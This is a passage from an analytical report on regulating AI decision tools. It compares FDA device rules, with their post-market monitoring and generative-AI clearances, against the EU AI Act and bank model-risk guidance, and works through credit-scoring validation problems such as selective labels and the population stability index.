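Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The American Hospital Association made a similar proposal in an earlier comment to FDA, according to 24x7, suggesting that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could speed up clearance.

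Replacing some testing before sale with monitoring afterwards also exposes patients to faults before anyone finds them. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations with patients a month and gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of them, or about 50. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones in the first month. Testing the chatbot on 600 realistic conversations before sale would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one, without endangering anybody. Monitoring is better at finding faults that arise later, such as those from a model update, or that appear only with real patients.

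FDA would also have to require makers to provide monitoring data in return for an early launch, but AdvaMed and other trade groups have resisted new monitoring rules, Healthcare Dive reported. If monitoring stays largely voluntary, FDA may never get the data, even though the maker has launched early. Giese expects FDA to require monitoring routinely through special controls but finds it unclear how the agency would enforce this. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but that this was "not always happening".

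FDA has made such an offer before. Lenz cites existing guidance that says data collected after sale may settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but says FDA has been reluctant to apply it. If the therapy tool's exclusions hold and clinicians respond to alerts, the trade is reasonable for that tool, because a mediocre session usually does little lasting harm. The trade is hard to justify for the chest-pain tool, where a single wrong answer can be fatal.

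### TEMPO and the AI Airlock

FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Selected companies can sell digital health devices without prior authorization while collecting data on their use, which they are expected to include in a later 510(k) or De Novo submission. Giese lists four participants: Limbic; SonderMind, a behavioral health company; Cadence, whose algorithm adjusts blood pressure drugs; and Dexcom, with a metabolic program that includes generative AI.

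By late August 2026, Medicare patients with depression could phone Unpacked for 20-minute sessions. Limbic's clinicians reviewed the sessions and received alerts. FDA had not authorized the product. Giese infers that FDA considered the evidence sufficient for the market, but outsiders don't know what FDA reviewed, and letting a company into a pilot is a weaker judgment than finding its device safe and effective. TEMPO has put products into use but has not yet produced results.

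The British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is running a different experiment, the AI Airlock, a "sandbox" launched in 2024 in which selected makers work through regulatory problems with the agency's staff. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The first five products included Philips software that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report, and SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The MHRA has published lessons from the pilot on matters such as detecting invented content, and has since taken in a second group of products. These lessons may help other makers design their tests, but they can't show how a product performs across thousands of patients, which TEMPO should eventually reveal.

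### Which generative devices FDA has authorized

After the August paper came out, a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device. But McGuireWoods reported that the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models.

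FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, according to the agency's database. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) examined the public documents. The software converses with patients and records their blood glucose, but fixed rules calculate the insulin dose within limits set by a clinician. The predicate was an ordinary insulin-dose calculator, and the submission contained no clinical testing. FDA also authorized a change plan, under which any changes must leave the dosing rules intact. The documents do not name a foundation model. Innolitics was unsure whether a June announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one.

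The two claims are compatible if the department classifies UpDoc by its dose calculation and ignores its conversation, though the department has not explained its reasoning. The conversation still affects safety, because if the software records a glucose reading of 118 when the patient said 180, the rules will produce the wrong dose even though they work as designed.

In September 2026, DeepHealth received FDA clearance for software built on a foundation model, but according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, which makers can test in the ordinary way. Three tools that draft radiology reports have a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with FDA during development and priority in review but does not permit sale. Hall (2026) reported Cognita's designation in March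 in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc's followed in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai announced its own in November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026).

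FDA appears to have cleared at least one device with a generative component, but none whose main clinical output is free text. Many generative products never reach FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most companies were keeping to administrative and similar uses until FDA clarified its requirements. Luis Gil Abinader, of the nonprofit Generation Patient, wanted more oversight of general chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. Whether device law applies depends on intended use, so a company that makes no medical claim for its chatbot can remain outside it even when many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

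## Judging whether the regime can be carried to other fields

Device law covers only medicine, so a company whose software scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or forecasts court rulings has no obligations to FDA under it, even if the software was built the same way as a sepsis tool. Several scholars and institutes have proposed an FDA-like agency for AI, and the European Union has gone further by applying product-safety rules to all of these fields in a single law. How well such rules work outside medicine depends on how much they rely on features of medicine that other fields lack.

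### What device regulation relies on

The steps from intended use to monitoring depend on seven conditions. The table gives a one-line test for each and lists what is weakened most if the condition is not met.

| Condition | Test | What suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Can the maker name the people, the user, the decision and the time window in one sentence? | Validation, which has no claim to test |
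| An agreed outcome | Would two qualified reviewers, working separately, classify most cases the same way? | The reference standard |
| Outcomes that can be observed | Can someone find out what happened to the people the tool rejected or did not flag? | Error rates and monitoring |
| A product that is much the same across sites | Do results at one site predict results at the next? | Testing once for many buyers |
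| A tool meant to serve the person assessed | Does that person usually gain when the output is correct? | Accuracy as a measure of benefit |
| A professional with duties to that person | Can that person hold the user to account for a careless decision? | Human review as a safeguard |
| An expert regulator able to refuse entry | Can a body that understands the evidence keep the product off the market? | The maker's incentive to produce evidence |

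Medicine does not fully meet these conditions. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for Epic's second model. But the Michigan researchers could use patient records to determine who had sepsis and measure how poorly the first model performed. A field can therefore fall short on one or two conditions and still use most of the steps.

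Some gaps are much more serious than others. If nobody can observe what would have happened to rejected people, a larger study won't help. If a tool serves someone other than the person it assesses, making it more accurate may not benefit that person. A correct sepsis flag helps the patient, but when a hiring tool correctly ranks an applicant eleventh for ten jobs, only the employer benefits.

The professional's duties matter for a similar reason. A physician who reviews a sepsis flag owes a duty to the patient and can lose a license for neglecting it. A recruiter or loan officer mainly answers to an employer. Wrongly rejecting an applicant may do the employer little harm, so the recruiter has less reason to look for that mistake.

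### Proposals for an FDA-like agency

The best-known proposal is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law would cope badly with harm from complex algorithms, because such harm is hard to detect, trace and attribute to anyone. He proposed a new federal agency that would sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. It could also require disclosure or restrict how people used algorithms.

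Two institutes later studied FDA for lessons about AI. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended requiring developers of foundation models to prove safety to an independent regulator at several points and giving the regulator continuing access to information. The AI Now Institute in New York, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), emphasized that FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. It also warned that effectiveness is hard to define for AI with no specific use, and that FDA-style control suits some points in the AI supply chain better than others.

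Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined *approval regulation* as a system in which the government licenses a product partly or wholly on the basis of required experiments. They thought a simple version would fit the most advanced general-purpose models poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and many companies share in building and using a model. They did not rule out approval, and expected better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to make it more feasible.

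These objections are weaker for a credit score or a hiring tool, because each has a narrow use and an identifiable seller. Such tools meet other conditions less well, especially that the tool serves the person it assesses and that someone can observe what happens to the people it rejects. The debate about general-purpose models therefore doesn't settle whether approval would work for credit scoring or hiring.

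The proposals also tend to describe a stricter FDA than the one that regulates AI devices. The agency Tutt proposes would require trials to prove safety and effectiveness, which resembles drug approval. But FDA clears almost all AI-enabled devices through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one. An agency that copied this practice would often accept a new credit-scoring model based on a comparison with an existing score, even if no one had shown that the existing score was fair.

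Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared the US device regime with the oversight of sentencing tools, which estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Rost rated accountability "strong" under FDA and "strained" for the sentencing tools, because no system exists for reporting or investigating the tools' errors. The ratings are one person's judgments, and "strong" seems generous when so many of FDA's public summaries omit basic facts. Rost also usefully pointed out that the sentencing tools are simple statistical models hidden by trade secrecy, so forced disclosure and a right to contest the result would fix much of the problem without a new agency.

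### Whether some predictions should be used at all

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raised a more basic problem in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight applications, including predicting reoffending, job performance and creditworthiness, and found that seven objections applied to every one and that redesigning the tool would not easily remove them.

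Two of the objections concern accuracy. The people an organization uses a tool on often differ from those in the training data, and social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Good validation and monitoring would reveal both problems. The other five objections would remain even if the tool became more accurate.

First, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a university can tutor 100 students and wants to prevent dropouts. Among the 100 students at highest risk, 80 will leave without help, and tutoring would keep 5 of them. Among another 100 students, 40 will leave without help, and tutoring would keep 15. If the university uses a tool that ranks risk perfectly and tutors the first group, it will keep ten fewer students than if it had tutored the second. To choose the better group, it needs to know whom tutoring would help rather than who is likely to leave.

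A tool may also predict a convenient substitute for what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Differences between groups may have causes that no change to the algorithm can remove. People may change their behavior to suit the model. Finally, a proper appeal takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the tool. If a lender rejects 2,000 applicants, a quarter of them appeal and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours of staff time.

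Defenders of these tools can reply that someone will make the decision anyway. A loan officer who refuses an applicant is also predicting the future, often less consistently than a model and without leaving a record that anyone can test. This is a good reply for lending, where the decision has to depend on whether the borrower is likely to repay. It is weaker for criminal sentencing, because a court can base a sentence on what the defendant did without predicting anything.

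Wang and colleagues would put the burden of justifying such a tool on its developer. FDA rarely has to consider whether a prediction is legitimate, since hardly anyone objects to hospitals looking for sepsis. In other fields, someone has to settle that question before testing starts, because validation studies measure how often a tool is right, which doesn't establish that an organization is entitled to use it.

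### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is the largest attempt so far to apply one product-safety regime across fields. It bans some of the disputed uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and some predictions that a person will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not cover tools that also use objective facts linked to criminal activity.

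The Act allows *high-risk* systems, the category below prohibited ones, under conditions. Software can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under EU product laws such as the one on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes credit scoring, recruitment, and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Whether Annex III covers a tool largely depends on who uses it. The list includes a tool that helps a judge apply the law, but not one that a law firm uses to estimate its client's chances.

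| | Sepsis warning | Credit scoring | Hiring | Help for judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Device that needs an outside check | Annex III, point 5 | Annex III, point 4 | Annex III, point 8 |
| Who checks it before sale | Outside body | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Main rules apply from | August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| User must assess effects on rights | Generally no | Yes | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Yes |
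| Right to an explanation | Generally no | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organization that uses the system in its work. A bank that builds its own credit score is both. A provider can declare that a tool on the list is not high-risk if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people. Ranking applicants or borrowers normally involves profiling, so providers can seldom use this exception for tools that do it.

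### Risk management and documentation

The Act requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider also has to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, much as a device maker sets acceptance criteria, but the Act does not supply the thresholds. The maker of a sepsis tool can defend a sensitivity of 80% by weighing missed cases against false alarms, since both affect patients. The provider of a hiring tool has to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and has no comparable way to weigh that against an employer's savings.

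Technical documentation covers the system's purpose, design, data, test results, human oversight and planned changes. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for it. Most of the documentation is confidential, as with a submission to FDA, but authorities can ask for it. Deployers receive instructions that should state the system's accuracy and known risks. Systems on the Annex III list also need an entry in an EU database, most of which is public, but the entry contains far less than a good model card.

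### Who checks the system

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body confirms that a product meets the requirements. The outside bodies, called *notified bodies*, are independent organizations that national authorities designate. They do much of the work that FDA reviewers do in the United States, although the manufacturer chooses and pays them.

Providers of AI systems for credit scoring, hiring and courts check their own compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III go through "internal control", with no notified body. Under this procedure, as set out in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its own quality system, examines its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed and monitors the system as that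 documentation describes.

EU device law puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis and treatment in at least class IIa, which requires an outside check. The maker of sepsis-warning software therefore needs a notified body to review it. As part of the device review, that body examines the quality system and checks whether the software meets the AI requirements. It can see the training and test data and ask for further tests.

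Biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, are the only uses in Annex III for which a notified body can be compulsory. A provider that fully applies harmonized standards, the technical standards that support EU law, can choose to do the check itself. If the standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body reviews the provider's quality system and technical documentation and continues to monitor the quality system.

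The EU relied so heavily on self-checks because existing certification bodies knew about product safety but had little experience with credit or hiring. Lawmakers therefore limited outside checks, at least for an initial period. The Commission can extend them to the other uses after considering how well self-checks work and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It would probably also have to add codes to a new list of the categories in which notified bodies can seek designation, which covers products and biometrics but not credit, hiring or courts.

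The Act therefore does not meet the checklist's last condition in these three fields. No one outside the company has to see the evidence before the product is on sale. National authorities can later investigate, order changes, remove a system from the market and impose fines, but only once they know that something is wrong.

### Changes and monitoring

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

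This resembles FDA's change plan, except that the provider of a credit score writes the plan, assesses it and later decides whether each update has followed it. FDA reviews the sepsis tool's plan before authorizing the tool, and a European notified body would see the planned changes to such a tool as part of its assessment. If the credit score's plan let every update lose two points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, nobody outside the company would have to approve that rule.

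It can also be hard to say when a system has become a different one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage tool, licensed to twelve institutions, that its provider retrains nightly for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

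Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only while it keeps the same function, the same commitments (on accuracy, fairness and explanation, for example) and the same level of performance on them. Under this test, the triage tool has probably become a new system unless the provider had planned the changes. The test could also help decide whether evidence from one of the twelve sites applies to another, a question for which Ferrario finds no clear criterion in the Act. It may be too strict for everyday use, since almost any retraining alters performance a little. A provider would have to state how large a difference matters, as it does when it sets acceptance criteria in a change plan.

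The European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out the provider's duty to monitor the system throughout its lifetime after sale, under a written plan and using performance data from deployers or other sources. Banks can build this monitoring into the internal controls that financial law already requires. As written, the duty is wider than in the United States, where it covers only some types of device. But the provider, like the maker of a sepsis tool, has difficulty getting outcome data from its customers. If lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, they cannot report those outcomes to the provider.

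### The new dates and the missing standards

The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed both dates. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products.

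The main reason was that the standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so the standards would turn general duties into specific tests. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies published the first standard, on quality management, that month, and the rest were still in development. Without the standards, an outside body must assess a biometric provider's system, but a credit-scoring provider still assesses its own, with fewer specific tests to apply.

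Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the EU only gained time. That is largely true of the core duties, which the Omnibus changed little, but the extra time could help if the standards arrive well before December 2027.

The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a particular model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring system first sold on December 1, 2027, the day before the rules apply, could therefore stay outside them indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include courts, have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

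The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to leave an old model alone, just as slow 510(k) reviews can. A lender whose model has become less accurate might avoid retraining it for fear of losing the exemption. The Act treats a significant design change as essentially the same as a substantial modification, and whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment. An older system has never had one, so it is unclear how much retraining the exemption allows.

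### How the Act fits with device law

A European sepsis tool has to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. The EU's device coordination group and its AI board explained how in their June 2025 guidance, MDCG 2025-6. The tool's risk class under device law determines whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, not the other way around. The manufacturer can keep one quality system and one set of technical documentation for both laws. The guidance is not legally binding; *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is true of the coordination group's documents in general. It also predates the Omnibus, so manufacturers can't rely on it for dates or for details the Omnibus amended.

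The Omnibus kept medical devices under both laws but tried to reduce the overlap. A device that also appears in Annex III, as some emergency triage software may, follows only the device procedure. Notified bodies that already review devices can assess the AI requirements if their existing designation shows certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the Act's requirements can be limited there.

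Medical devices may still be removed from most of the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move them to the part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery. Germany's TÜV association, whose members include testing companies, warned against such a "sector exit" in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members could lose work under the change, which is a reason to treat the warning with caution but not to dismiss it. A panel at a conference in Barcelona wanted simpler rules for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

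If the reform passes in that form, the Act's high-risk requirements would apply directly to credit, hiring and courts but no longer to medicine, the field that best meets the conditions for them. Patients might lose little, because device law would still require an outside check. The other three fields have no similar law on product testing.

### Whether product rules can protect rights

Product-safety law assumes that a regulator can reduce a danger to an acceptable level and confirm this by testing. Critics of the EU AI Act argue that this assumption doesn't hold for rights. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argued in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that product-safety methods are a poor fit for fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the Act would leave important choices to private standards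 bodies with little experience of fundamental rights.

Suppose a credit-scoring tool rejects 5% of creditworthy men and 8% of creditworthy women. A standard can specify how to measure the 3-point gap, but a court or an equality authority has to judge whether the gap is lawful, based on its cause, the lender's reasons and whether a fairer method was available. A certificate that the provider has tested for bias doesn't establish that the gap is lawful, and customers may wrongly take it as proof that the tool is fair.

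The main reply is that the Act adds to rights law without replacing it. Data protection and equality law still apply to a system that has passed its conformity assessment. The Act can also make those laws easier to enforce, because it requires companies to keep records that a claimant or an authority could not otherwise obtain. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request these records, though since the Omnibus they do so through the market surveillance authority.

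The Omnibus also made it easier to check for discrimination. Companies often lack data on ethnicity or health, and EU law restricts its use. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Anyone relying on this permission must show that other data would not suffice, restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The extension does not require deployers to check for bias.

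Two further provisions have no real equivalent in US device regulation. The first is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Before first using a high-risk system from the Annex III list, certain deployers must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how they will handle complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance. Under the Omnibus, deployers can reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire.

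This assessment requires the deployer, which makes the decision, to answer the right questions, and the provider's tests cannot do that. But the deployer assesses itself, and it has to notify the authority of the results without needing approval. An ordinary private employer does not have to do the assessment. The Act therefore lets a company buy a hiring tool that no outside body has checked and use it without formally assessing its effect on applicants' rights. The company still has to follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used.

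The second provision is a right to an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives the wording. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is on the Annex III list and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose sepsis was missed by an AI tool would normally have no such right under the Act, because the tool would not normally be on that list.

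The right formally took effect on August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules classifying credit scoring and hiring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people may struggle to rely on the right before then. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, the right will probably have limited practical effect even afterwards. EU data protection law already has a similar right for some automated decisions, and the new one applies only where other EU law does not provide it. The new right could still help when a person makes the final decision using an AI score, which the older right may not cover.

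European consumer organizations want explanations that people can use to challenge a decision, according to BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). An applicant who learns that a short employment history lowered their score can correct any wrong dates in it. But the explanation will not show whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, because that appears only in the results for many applicants. The provider and the deployer hold those results, so an individual who suspects discrimination will usually need an equality body or a court to obtain them.

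## Applying the steps to credit scoring

A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default (fall seriously behind on repayments). US lenders have used these models for most of the past 50 years, so they know far more than hospitals about how predictive tools fail in use. Suppose a lender offers three-year personal loans of up to $10,000 and builds its own model to decide which applications to approve.

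### Stating the use

Medical-device practice applies to this step almost unchanged. The lender can state in one sentence that the model estimates the probability that an adult applying for one of these loans will be at least 90 days late with a payment within 24 months. The lender's payment records will show who defaulted, leaving reviewers little room for the kind of disagreement that can arise over whether a patient had sepsis.

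The lender still has to set its definition of default before testing, because counting people as defaulters once they are 30 days late instead of 90 would change the results. A model built for personal loans may also do badly on mortgages. Bank supervisors advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use, but the bank does not need permission.

### Who checks the model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the main US advice on checking bank models for 15 years. It recommended that banks state each model's purpose, test and document it, and review it at least once a year. The people who validated a model should generally not have built or used it, and should have no stake in the result. The aim was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough influence to get a faulty model changed.

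On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a looser text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Banks should still challenge their models, compare predictions with outcomes and monitor performance. But there is no longer an annual minimum, and the quality of a validation now depends on its rigor rather than on where the validators sit in the organization. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and the three agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

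| | FDA, for a sepsis tool | Supervisors, for a bank's default model |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks before use | The maker, then FDA | The bank's own staff or a firm it hires |
| Permission before use | Required | Not required |
| Legal force | Binding special controls | Guidance only |
| Published evidence | Usually a public summary | None required |
| Review in service | Monitoring plan required | Frequency left to the bank |

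Like the EU's rules for credit scoring, this regime leaves the check before use to the company. There is a reasonable case for this. A device maker gets paid when a hospital buys its sepsis tool, whether or not the tool catches sepsis. But a bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to find that particular error, and supervisors can examine its work later.

The weakness is that the validators and developers have the same employer, and supervisors have given up much of their leverage. Under the new guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank with an urgent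 business need can also use a model before finishing validation if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use. The maker of a sepsis tool ordinarily could not sell it before finishing validation, even with such precautions.

Device law also places its main duties on the maker, whereas bank guidance places them on the user. A bank that buys a score from a vendor should validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code, the data and the method. The guidance does not cover lenders that are not banking organizations.

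### Validating a model when nobody sees the rejected applicants

For approved borrowers, validation works much as it does for devices. The lender can build the model on loans from 2020 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023 to see whether it still works on later borrowers. Lenders often report the AUC or the *KS statistic*. The KS is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below that score. If 65% of defaulters and 25% of other borrowers score below 600, and the gap is no larger at any other score, the KS is 0.40.

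Both figures leave out the people the lender turned down. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those default. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The table compares two possibilities.

| | If 8% of the rejected would have defaulted | If 30% would have |
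|---|---|---|
| Bad risks the model rejected | 32 | 120 |
| Good risks the model rejected | 368 | 280 |
| Share of all bad risks caught | 52% (32 of 62) | 80% (120 of 150) |

The lender's records show 600 loans, 30 defaults and 400 refusals in both columns. A study of 100,000 applicants would leave the same uncertainty. A hospital can review the charts of patients without flags to count the sepsis cases its tool missed, but a lender cannot check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

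The difference matters to the lender as well as to applicants. If the lender earns $400 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,000 on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. Lending to all 400 rejected applicants would have earned it $19,200 at a default rate of 8%, but lost it $368,000 at 30%.

The most reliable remedy is to approve some of the 400 applicants at random. If the lender approves 100 and 8 default, it can estimate the default rate to within about 5 percentage points; if 30 default, to within about 9. Either result would show which column is closer to the truth. But the lender has to wait two years for the answer, and if the true rate is 30%, the experiment costs it $92,000 and leaves about 30 people with a default on their credit records. Random approval is still easier to defend than hiding sepsis flags from a random sample of clinicians, because the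 applicants asked for the loan. The lender can reduce the cost by approving only people just below the cutoff or by offering smaller loans, but the results may not apply to other applicants or to full-size loans.

Some remedies need no experiment. Credit bureau records show how rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, but those who found another lender were probably better risks than those who did not, and their loans may have had different terms. A lender that assigns applications to loan officers at random can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. The lenient officers' additional approvals show how some borderline applicants repay. This comparison isn't possible where software makes all the decisions.

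Lenders also use *reject inference*, which estimates rejected applicants' missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar records. This is cheap and quick, but it assumes that a rejected applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same recorded income, debts and history. That assumption may be wrong if an officer rejected the applicant for a reason not in the record. The method is also of little use for applicants with very low scores, because the lender has approved nobody like them.

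Device-style validation therefore only partly suits credit scoring. A regulator that copied the FDA's requirements would get good evidence about approved borrowers, but it would have to rely mostly on assumptions about everyone else unless it also required something like random approvals.

### Documenting and changing the model

The technical file carries over easily, since banks already document their models. Unlike the sepsis card, the card for a model that predicts default would need to state what share of applicants the lender rejected and how the lender estimated their default rate. A card that gave only the AUC for approved borrowers could mislead a bank considering buying the model.

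Banks need no equivalent of FDA's change plan, because they can retrain a model without a new submission. A bank should still compare every update with the original model and with the best earlier version, so that small losses in performance don't add up.

That comparison is harder for a lender than for a device maker. The sepsis tool's maker can run the old and new versions on the same 1,600 patients. Suppose a retrained default model would reject 50 borrowers whom the old model approved and approve 50 applicants whom the old model rejected. The lender knows how the 50 borrowers repaid but has no outcomes for the 50 applicants, who are the ones it is about to lend to. A lender that already approves a few applicants at random can test both models on that sample.

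### Monitoring and the stability index

Monitoring is where credit has most to teach other fields. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which shows how far the mix of applicants has moved since the lender built the model. The lender divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

where the sum runs over the bands, the expected share is the proportion of applicants in a band at development, and the actual share is the proportion now. Suppose there are two bands, with half the applicants in each at development, and the split is now 60/40. The band that grew contributes 0.10 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.50) = 0.018. The one that shrank contributes −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022. The PSI is about 0.04.

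By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little has changed and one above 0.25 calls for investigation. These limits are the same however many applicants there are. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants a month, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 in roughly a third of months. With 10,000 applicants, a shift from a 50/50 to a 60/40 split between two bands could not plausibly be chance, yet its PSI of 0.04 counts as stable.

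Like other checks that use no outcomes, the PSI can miss concept drift. For example, a recession might double borrowers' default rates from 8% to 16% in the lower band and from 2% to 4% in the upper band. Total defaults would double, but the PSI would stay at zero if the same kinds of people kept applying.

The lender therefore also needs outcomes, and collecting them takes far less work than in a hospital. Its systems record every missed payment, so nobody has to review charts. If it makes 1,000 loans a month and 5% default, each month's loans eventually produce about 50 defaults, enough for the sequential tests that hospitals can use. However, the full count takes 24 months. Meanwhile, the lender can watch earlier signs, such as the share of borrowers 30 days late after three months, although some of those borrowers will catch up.

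Device-style monitoring suits credit scoring well for approved borrowers, and a lender should find it easier than a hospital does. The supervisors no longer set a minimum frequency for these reviews, but a lender that stops monitoring will itself lose money on many of the errors.

### Whose losses count

Lenders and applicants have different interests, which is the most serious gap between credit and the conditions that device regulation relies on. If a lender earns $400 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, a wrong approval costs it ten times as much as a wrong refusal. Lending to applicants with a 10% risk of default would lose it $40 per loan on average, so it refuses them, although nine in ten would repay. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs the lender only $400 in profit, but that applicant may be unable to replace the car that gets them to work.

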